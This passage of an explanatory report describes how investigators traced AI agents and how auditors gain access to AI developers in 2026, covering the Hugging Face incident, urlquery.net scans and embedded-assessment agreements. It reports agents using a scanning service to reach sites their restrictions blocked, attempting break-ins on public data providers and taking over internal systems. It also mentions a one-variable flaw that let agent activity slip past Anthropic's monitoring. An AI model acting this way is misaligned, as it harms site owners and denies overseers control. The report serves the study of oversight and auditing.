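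OpenAI later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own, as the outsiders had concluded. This let them check their conclusion much as the known answer does in an auditing game. Combining weak and fairly separate clues worked here, though this is only one case.

collusion.wiki is frank about what the wiki cannot show. Its records contain what agents wrote to each other, but the reasoning that led them to write it is in OpenAI's files. The outsiders could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test. Some pages are lost for good, since the wiki did not save very short edits. Even the dates in the agents' names are misleading, because each agent had apparently been told that it was running on a different, randomly chosen day.

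### Thirty thousand scans

A second group, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), examined about 30,000 public scans from urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and records the result. The scans dated from November 2025 to September 2026 and may have come from AI agents. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the research organisation Transluce, they argue that agents used the service to reach parts of the internet that their restrictions were supposed to block.

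Cable and colleagues graded their claims by the strength of the evidence. They were fairly confident that the agents on the wiki were also responsible for activity from 6 March 2026, when somebody looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another as each failed. The last method was an elaborate technique that appeared in thousands of later requests. Those requests had many of the same targets as the agents' activity on the wiki, and both collapsed on the same day. They were less sure that the same agents were responsible for the activity recorded in November 2025. Those records show only simple attempts to find theme-park data and Thai government data, which people and ordinary programs could also have made.

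The investigators were equally careful about attributing three attempts to break into public data providers in May and June. They directly linked two, against the website Data USA and an Australian government health institute, to the agents that OpenAI had acknowledged, because the targets, methods and timing matched. They did not directly link the third, against a library at the University of New Mexico, to those agents.

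None of the three attempts appeared to succeed, but Cable and colleagues warned that they could see only public scans, and that agents might have succeeded through private scans or by another route. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably concerned the same incident, at least in part. If so, the public records contained only the failed attempts, and an investigator who assumed the records were complete would have wrongly concluded that the agents had failed.

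They also suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour during training, since the methods became more ambitious from November to June. The records fit this idea but don't prove it, they say, because a change of model or a harder set of tasks could have produced the same sequence. Searching the training records could help to separate these explanations, but even METR's investigators, who came much closer to those records, were not allowed to search them.

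### What each position gave

The two kinds of investigation were good at different things.

| | Investigators inside OpenAI | Investigators with public traces |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | Known from the start | Inferred from names, addresses, targets and timing |
| Why the agents acted | Written reasoning, mostly read by AI analysts | A guess from what they posted or requested |
| How complete the records were | Tested with a random sample | Mostly unknown |
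| Dates and questions | Agreed with OpenAI | Chosen by the investigators |
| Who can check the data | OpenAI and the three investigators | Anyone who downloads the published data |

The outsiders' freedom to choose dates mattered because evidence from urlquery.net suggests that the behaviour began at least four months before the week METR's investigators examined. If that is right, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of behaviour that had been visible on public websites since the spring, and the faults of ExploitGym alone would not fully explain it. The agents on the wiki and those behind the attempted break-ins were doing ordinary research tasks, not an impossible hacking exercise.

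Outsiders can do this only when a system leaves traces in public. The bank's assistant leaves none, except what its customers save. The message board at OpenAI was not public either, so outside investigators could not have read its 70,000 messages and files unless the company shared them.

### How independent was it?

Critics objected mainly to the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. OpenAI set the dates, approved the questions, selected the data and had a say in the published text. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging its severity. His criticism carries some weight because Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, is Redwood's chief scientist.

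Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected the argument that trade secrets make outside access impossible. She said that outside experts already inspect nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also care about intellectual property. This is a good reply, but it does not settle how much of a model's design an inspector should be free to publish.

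METR answered part of this criticism in advance. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an incident. These considerations affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

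This is an honest admission, and it helps readers judge the likely direction of any bias. Investigators who hope to be invited back are likely to soften their criticism, so the descriptions of OpenAI may be kinder than they would otherwise have been. Numbers such as the 93 traced messages are harder to soften. The drafting history also suggests that the team had some influence. Its first two drafts said plainly that the data were incomplete, and after each one OpenAI invited the investigators back, eventually giving them about a thousand more transcripts.

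But this influence depended on OpenAI's co-operation. Platformer noted that nothing had required the company to disclose so much, and OpenAI could have kept to its original offer of two days. The investigators would then have had to publish before tracing any messages, and without knowing that their transcripts covered less than a third of the activity in the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises similar objections to the embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November, under which the company still controls much of what the assessors can see.

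## Interviews, surveys and testimony: who knows what inside an organisation

Records can show what a system did, but an investigator has to ask the people who work at the company to learn whether any of them could have explained it. Court testimony and interviews suggest that each person usually knows only part of a large system. Newer evidence on AI-written code raises the possibility that nobody knows some parts at all.

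### Early warnings

A programmer can write every rule in a program without knowing what the program will do. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described the programmer as the only lawgiver in a universe of almost unlimited complexity (Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*). In a passage from the same book, quoted by the blogger Natalie, he rejects the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, because programming is usually experimental. The University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn't do* summarises his view that large AI programs are incomprehensible. In its example, a person may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

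In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum lists "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), explain this as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. This difficulty can remain after the facts are clear. The bank could establish that its filter deleted the warning about 90 days' interest and still not know whether to blame the supplier who wrote the rule, the manager who bought the filter or the engineer who installed it without testing it.

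Machine learning makes it harder to divide a system into parts that separate people can look after. By 2015, engineers had a name for the problem: "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a loan model estimates an applicant's income from two figures, the income on the application form (F) and the payments into the applicant's account (P):

estimate = 0.5 × F + 0.5 × P.

One team removes the form from the process and retrains the model, which now uses P alone. A £1,000 error in the payments figure used to shift the estimate by £500 and now shifts it by £1,000. The team that maintains the payments data has changed nothing, and may not know that its mistakes now affect the estimate twice as much.

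### Fifty-five systems at Facebook

The best-known testimony about such ignorance comes from a lawsuit that Facebook users brought after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British consulting firm used personal information from millions of accounts to target political advertisements. In November 2019 the users' lawyers asked for everything Facebook held on the people named in the suit.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022) recounts what followed. Facebook produced over a million pages, mostly from a tool that lets any user download their own information. In October 2020, a judge ruled that the company also had to produce data it had obtained from others and data it had inferred, but Facebook produced nothing more in response to the requests. A year later, Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed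 technical expert, ordered Facebook to list and describe the systems that might hold such data. Facebook supplied the list without the descriptions.

In March 2022 Garrie questioned two veteran engineers, Eugene Zarashaw and Steven Elia, about 55 of these systems. The Intercept (2022) reported on the hearing after the court unsealed the transcript.

| What Garrie wanted to know | What Zarashaw answered |
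|---|---|
| What the systems on the list hold | No single person could say, and finding out would take "a significant team effort" |
| Where all the data on one account is | Several advertising teams would have to trace it |
| Whether a diagram shows where one system stores its data | Such documents are rare, and the code is often "its own design document" |
| What the download tool leaves out | Finding the gaps would take more work than creating the download files had taken |
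| Which systems hold data inferred by machines | "I don't know" |

Neither engineer recognised every system on the list, according to HuffPost. Zarashaw said the lack of documents had terrified him too when he joined.

In a statement that appears in Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*, Meta replied that nobody should be surprised if no single engineer can say where each piece of information is stored, and pointed to its investment in privacy controls. The point about engineers is reasonable, since none at a company of that size could know everything. But Garrie had also asked for diagrams and descriptions, which a company can keep without any one person knowing it all.

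The Intercept summed up the engineers' response as "They don't know", but Zarashaw's first two answers were more hopeful, because he thought that teams working together could find out. In those cases the knowledge was spread across teams, and nobody had yet collected it.

The testimony also calls for caution, because a company that wants to avoid a search benefits if the court believes the search is nearly impossible. In February 2023 the judge found that Facebook and its law firm had made a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the plaintiffs, including over what Facebook had collected about them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2023) made Facebook and the firm pay $925,078.51.

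However, in an internal document from 2021 that was leaked to the press, Facebook employees had already admitted that the company could not adequately control or explain how its systems used data. They compared user data to ink poured into a lake. Facebook was probably ignorant of much of its own system and unwilling to share what it did know.

The two sides eventually made more progress with a program than with witnesses. Facebook searched its data warehouse with a tool that recognises user identification numbers and found 11,051 tables that might contain the plaintiffs' data. Garrie ordered the company to hand over the column names of all these tables. Each side would then choose 250 tables to search, and Facebook would report how much of the data in them it had not already produced from other sources.

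Like the test in which METR's investigators traced messages from OpenAI's message board, this checks one collection of records against another. But METR's team drew its messages at random, while the lawyers were to pick the tables they thought most useful, so the result could not have shown how much was missing from the other 10,551 tables. The parties told the court in August 2022 that they had settled.

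### What gets lost between teams

Facebook is one company, and its engineers were speaking under legal pressure. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people from 28 organisations that build products with machine learning. The teams had to work together to set requirements, supply data and build the model into the product. Most of their difficulties concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process.

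The bank could lose a different fact at each of these points. Its product managers might know that customers must hear about every charge, but tell the model's developers only to keep answers short. The staff who write the savings leaflets might know that one is out of date. The developers might know that their model puts warnings at the end of an answer, but not tell the people who install the filter. None of these facts is technical or secret, and each would take one sentence to pass on.

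*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) reports that one team had four machine-learning scientists for every software engineer, which left the engineers little time to help. It also suggests that scientists should document the whole system for everyone involved rather than for other scientists.

Keeping more records is hard because someone has to decide what to record. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organisations that use algorithms for tasks such as hiring and purchasing, argues that this decision probably requires a detailed understanding of how the system was designed and how it operates. A bank that doesn't know its filter removes facts has no reason to store each draft beside the final answer, so its records are likely to be poorest on the matters it understands least.

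Interviews are a good way to find out where knowledge gets lost, but these interviews cannot show how often a company is left with nobody who could reconstruct its product. The sample of 28 organisations is small and probably not random. The researchers interviewed only 45 people, so at least 11 organisations supplied just one person, and the researchers heard only one side of any disagreement there.

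### What suppliers can see of each other

Colleagues at the same company can ask each other what they know, but contracts and trade secrets make this harder between companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what one company can see along an algorithmic supply chain the "accountability horizon". The bank, for example, knows its filter supplier but may not know whose model the filter runs on.

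*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts. Each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions and sees only those. The company that hosts the bank's model might add "answer in no more than two sentences", while the bank adds "always mention charges". On a simple question the model can follow both. On a complicated one it may leave out the charges to stay within two sentences. Each company would find nothing wrong with its own instruction, but anyone who saw both would spot the conflict.

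Sharing what suppliers know would not reveal every fault, as Neumann and Singh suggested with their blended soup. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, so that the business at the end of the supply chain does not carry all of it.

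Much of this argument comes from legal and conceptual work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between companies. It mentions an exception, a 2023 study in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers and described a chain of modular AI components and services.

Developers' public disclosures are easier to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores companies that develop large, general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies often publish results from capability and risk tests but say much less about their methods, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

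Part of the fall may come from the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The newcomers alone are an unlikely explanation. If the other nine companies had averaged 58, the overall average would still have been

(9 × 58 + 4 × 0) / 13 = 40.2

even if all four newcomers had scored zero. The other nine must therefore have averaged less than 58, unless the newcomers disclosed almost nothing. Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI reports. The stricter indicators make it impossible to say from these totals how much of the decline is new secrecy.

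The index measures what developers tell the public, so a company could score zero and still understand its product perfectly. It also doesn't cover what a supplier tells a customer in private. Wan finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses score above average, which is slightly encouraging for the bank.

### Twice the code, fewer comments

Until recently, someone who wanted to know how a piece of software worked could usually look for the person who wrote it. This is becoming less useful as AI models write more of the code. The effect on what people know is easy to misjudge, because the amount of code produced, how much of it people review and how much they understand can change independently, and companies mostly measure the amount produced.

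*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on output and review. They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

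Output doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. To exclude changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times across the company while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewed with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Coverage by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

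These percentages understate the change, because they apply to a much larger total. For every 100 pull requests before the announcement there were about 310 at the end, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

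People therefore wrote comments on more changes than before, not fewer. But the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and after AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to make repairs than to add new features. He and colleagues warn that these coarse measures can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects.

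### Do developers understand what they ship?

He and colleagues did not measure comprehension, and nobody can infer it from review counts. A reviewer may read every line and approve without commenting, or correct a spelling mistake in code they don't understand.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI weakens developers' understanding of code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes their finding that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. The paper also cites a study by Martin-Lopez and others as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding. But it cites a controlled experiment by Borg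 and others, too, in which developers took over code that someone else had written with AI and found it no harder to change than ordinary code.

These findings are compatible, because code can be clear enough for the next person to maintain even if the person who submitted it never learned how it works. That gap in knowledge matters most when something breaks and the company asks the person who submitted the code to explain it.

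Staff at AI companies describe this happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who realises, on days when everything breaks, that they have "no idea what I've been up to". OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal, so the remarks show that the problem exists at leading laboratories but not how common it is.

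This would differ from the situation at Facebook, where Zarashaw could expect a team to work out where the data went because engineers had built the systems and could read the code. If a component's owners have never read its code, gathering them in one room will not reveal how it works. Somebody could still read the code from the beginning or ask an AI model to explain it. Asking a model is much faster, but METR's investigators found their AI analysts credulous and sometimes plainly wrong. Noticing such errors takes a person who understands the subject.

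Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors should question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they failed, work on it would stop until they could explain it. Sensibly, nobody would have to understand every key aspect of the research, as long as each aspect is understood by at least one of the people responsible.

| What the auditors ask about | Understanding required |
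|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team worked | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is usual in the industry |

The proposal would catch a team that had stopped reading its own code, but it might miss a fault between teams. The engineers who installed the bank's new router and those who installed the new search could each explain their own part perfectly, but neither group knew that the router sent product codes while the search expected names. To find this mismatch, an auditor would also have to check that people could explain the connection between the two parts.

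### When nobody needs to know the whole

Engineers could fairly object that none of this is new. People have long run telephone networks, airliners and banks that no individual understands completely, and these mostly work. They do this with interfaces, documents and monitoring. An interface is a statement of what a part accepts and returns, so people can use the part without knowing what is inside.

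*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* recommends this approach for machine learning. The V-model is an engineering scheme that pairs each level of a design with tests at the same level. The study advises companies to document the system, its subsystems and its components, have each owner approve the documents, and track changes in terms everyone understands.

This would have prevented the fault in the router and search. If the search's interface had specified the full name of an account, an automatic test would have rejected the first product code, and nobody would have needed to know how either component worked. It might also have helped at Facebook. According to the leaked document, data could flow almost anywhere because of "open borders" between the company's systems. That was a design choice, so another company of the same size might have been able to answer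 Garrie's questions.

Interfaces help much less when a fault depends on meaning. The filter that deleted the warning about lost interest received and returned text, as its interface required. It broke the rule that a customer must hear about every charge, but that rule applied to the finished answer, not to any one component. The income model had the same kind of fault. The payments figure was still a valid number of pounds after the retraining, but its effect on the loan had doubled.

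Dividing knowledge of a system among people works when they can specify in advance everything one part needs from another, and can test for it where the parts meet. It works less well with language models, which may respond to a change of wording that no interface specification covers.

Monitoring can cover some of the gap because it can detect bad results whatever their cause. But it finds only what somebody has decided to measure, as Anthropic learned when its regular tests missed a decline that users had noticed. The bank could ask its assistant about early withdrawal once an hour and count the answers that leave out the penalty. If the assistant omitted it 7% of the time, this check would have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission within 42 hours. Nobody would need to understand the routers or filters to run it, but an employee would have to know that the penalty mattered and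 think of counting the omissions.

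## Agreements and laws: what access investigators get

No law required OpenAI to let METR's investigators into its offices in the summer of 2026, and the company decided how long they could stay. Investigators who want more dependable access need an agreement or a law. Whoever drafts one has to decide how much access an audit needs, and auditors disagree about that.

### Is black-box access enough?

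Casper and colleagues make five claims against audits that rely on black-box access alone:

1. An AI system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They therefore tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs bring out, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (messages that get round a model's safeguards).
2. Auditors cannot study the components separately, so they cannot trace a fault to its source.
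3. The results depend on which inputs the auditor chose, and can mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can also fix the tested answers and leave the flaw alone.
4. Methods that explain a decision from outside are unreliable, and a language model's own account of its reasons often doesn't match how it reached the decision.
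5. Auditors learn little about how to repair a fault. The company can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may not remove the cause.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs much faster than by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on a freely available model and sending the resulting text to the private ones. The technique is powerful, but outsiders can sometimes use it without special access to the model they are attacking.

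Another of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. An auditor without access to the model's internals can only collect examples, but one with access could check whether its internal activity differs according to the user's politics. If none of it did, the model would have no basis for adjusting its answers. This reasoning is sound, but auditors will rarely find no difference, because a model that understands what a user has written will usually register their politics, whether or not it then flatters them.

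Outside-the-box access gives auditors information about how a system was developed, including its training data. If they learn that a developer collected ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, they know which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that earlier checks had missed.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejected all five claims in a 2024 mathbabe blog post, *Black box auditing is fine*. She accepts that black-box auditors cannot separate components, explain decisions reliably or say much about repairs, but denies that these are flaws. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, such as whether a health-care algorithm treats Black patients badly, and the people who will fix the problem should find out where it went wrong. An auditor who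 also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they could gain by finding problems they knew how to fix.

She rejects the other two claims. Her company uses all the historical data it can get to see how the system treated real people, so it does not guess at inputs. She also doesn't mind how a system reasons, as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

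| Claim about black-box audits | What it concerns | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| They miss failures that unusual inputs cause | Measuring outcomes | O'Neil on common failures, Casper and colleagues on rare ones |
| They cannot separate components | Finding causes | Both sides accept the fact |
| Their results can mislead | Measuring outcomes | O'Neil, as long as conditions stay the same and the operator is honest |
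| They cannot explain decisions reliably | Finding causes | Both sides accept the fact |
| They give little help with repairs | Finding causes | Both sides accept the fact |

The two sides mostly disagree about what an audit is for. O'Neil's division of labour for finding causes works when one company owns the whole system and has engineers who can take over from the auditor. It works badly for the bank's assistant, because each of the four suppliers could blame another.

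Historical data help an auditor check outcomes. With a year of customers' conversations, an auditor could count the missing penalties without guessing how customers phrase the question. But the data contain only what has already happened, so they would not reveal a ten-letter trigger that nobody had yet typed. The reasoning behind a decision can also affect later outcomes. A loan program that uses postcodes in place of income might pass every test for racial bias in one city and fail when the bank opens branches in another.

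O'Neil's audits also start with more than black-box access as this report defines it. Companies hand over their records, or a regulator demands them, while someone who can only type questions into a website has nothing comparable.

Cen and Alur take a middle position, that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access keeps the developer's algorithms and data private and costs relatively little. Auditors can use it before a product's release and repeat the same audit after the developer retrains the model. But it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For those questions, Cen and Alur would give auditors other information as well. They think auditors often don't need access to the entire training process, because an audit meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

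This suits a regulator checking hundreds of hiring tools against one rule. It is much less suited to investigating a single serious failure, where the investigator can tailor everything to the case. The auditing games don't settle the question either, since white-box tools helped with some models and hindered with others. Casper and colleagues' most useful recommendation may be that auditors should always state what access they had, because a finding of no hidden behaviour means little without that information.

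### Risks inside the developer

Some risks depend less on the model than on what its developer does with it. A company may let AI agents write code and run experiments on its own computers. Whether this is safe depends on what the agents have permission to do, whether a program monitors them, and whether anyone reads its warnings. An outsider who tests the model through an API can't see any of these things.

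In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which then became much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Because the flaw was in the monitoring system and not in Claude, no amount of questioning Claude would have exposed it.

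Charnock and colleagues, in a paper from the research institute GovAI, call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. They want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. Assessments would run continuously, because a company's internal systems keep changing, and assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. Serious problems the company leaves unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

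An assessor on site can ask what a puzzling record means, request another one and compare what staff say with what the systems do. Sensitive files can also stay on the company's own machines. Companies still worry that visitors will overhear secrets and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already manage this risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and can read the inspected bank's systems but not change them. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised.

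Legal risk is harder to manage. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear being made to hand over an assessor's notes. Charnock and colleagues concede that while assessments are voluntary, a well-meaning company may expose itself to risks that a secretive one avoids.

Outside evaluators have often received only a model's final checkpoint (a saved version of its parameters), shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing for that case because most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model.

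Apollo Research also proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine earlier checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This might show them when an unwanted behaviour first appeared and what had rewarded it. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies agreed to them.

Results remain uncertain even with more access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then a group of agents, adds more sources of variation at each step.

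### The agreements of November 2026

As recently as June 2026, outside testing was much narrower. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning through an API. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

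OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering assessors checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, documents and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may reach |
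|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures OpenAI missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
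| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents, approved researchers |

METR may choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed run. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it "intends" to conduct the METR assessments, and that a second one, on monitoring, has only preliminary agreement. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

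Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If all of them work full time, that comes to roughly 500 person-days, against 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
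- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use will be hard to confirm without records of all internal use, or at least a way to estimate how many records are missing. METR's investigators could make that estimate from the agents' message board. Apollo would need a similar independent record, and its access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

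### Who decides what the public reads

All four organisations can publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, but the detailed terms differ. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its report.

Interviews have a stricter rule. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens interviews where they are most useful, on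 facts that people remember but nobody recorded.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, approves each team member, and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about at least some of the gaps in its access.

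Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, since a model of that kind was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read even the unpublished findings.

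Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. O'Neil's warning about auditors who also do repairs applies here. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but an organisation that helps correct a model's training is badly placed to judge the result independently.

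### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Transluce itself says it does not. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

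Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise, which he called "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

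One proposed standard had already existed for two months. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions.

| Condition | How OpenAI's agreements compare |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their reports and have no other significant business with the company | Transluce takes no payment and controls its text. Goodfire's role is less clearly independent. |
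| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Met |
| Evaluators can publish and can speak freely to the board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only a few stated interests. | Transluce can go to a board committee directly, but OpenAI can ask to remove any non-public information |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation for unwelcome findings | Transluce's published terms do not mention any |
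| Access equals that of highly privileged employees | Not met |

The critics are right that the agreement grants less access than was promised, but the assessments could still be useful. METR also had narrow access during its three weeks at Anthropic, and it found real flaws. The restrictions most hinder the search for problems that nobody has thought of, because assessors who can meet only approved staff and read only relevant files depend on OpenAI to know what is relevant.

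Even full employee-level access would not reveal everything. An assessor with the same access as one employee might have as partial a view as the Facebook engineers had. To do better, the assessor must be able to move between teams and compare their accounts, so limiting the assessor to approved staff from one department could harm the assessment more than keeping the visit short.

Anthropic's programme is at an earlier stage. It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and said in September that it was still working out access and reporting. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's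 work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. These ties seem hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on independence. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund their own work.

### Access by law

A company can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement, such as the White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed in September, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor. Some American states have gone further. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

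The European Union has three provisions that bear more directly on access. Each gives information to a different party.

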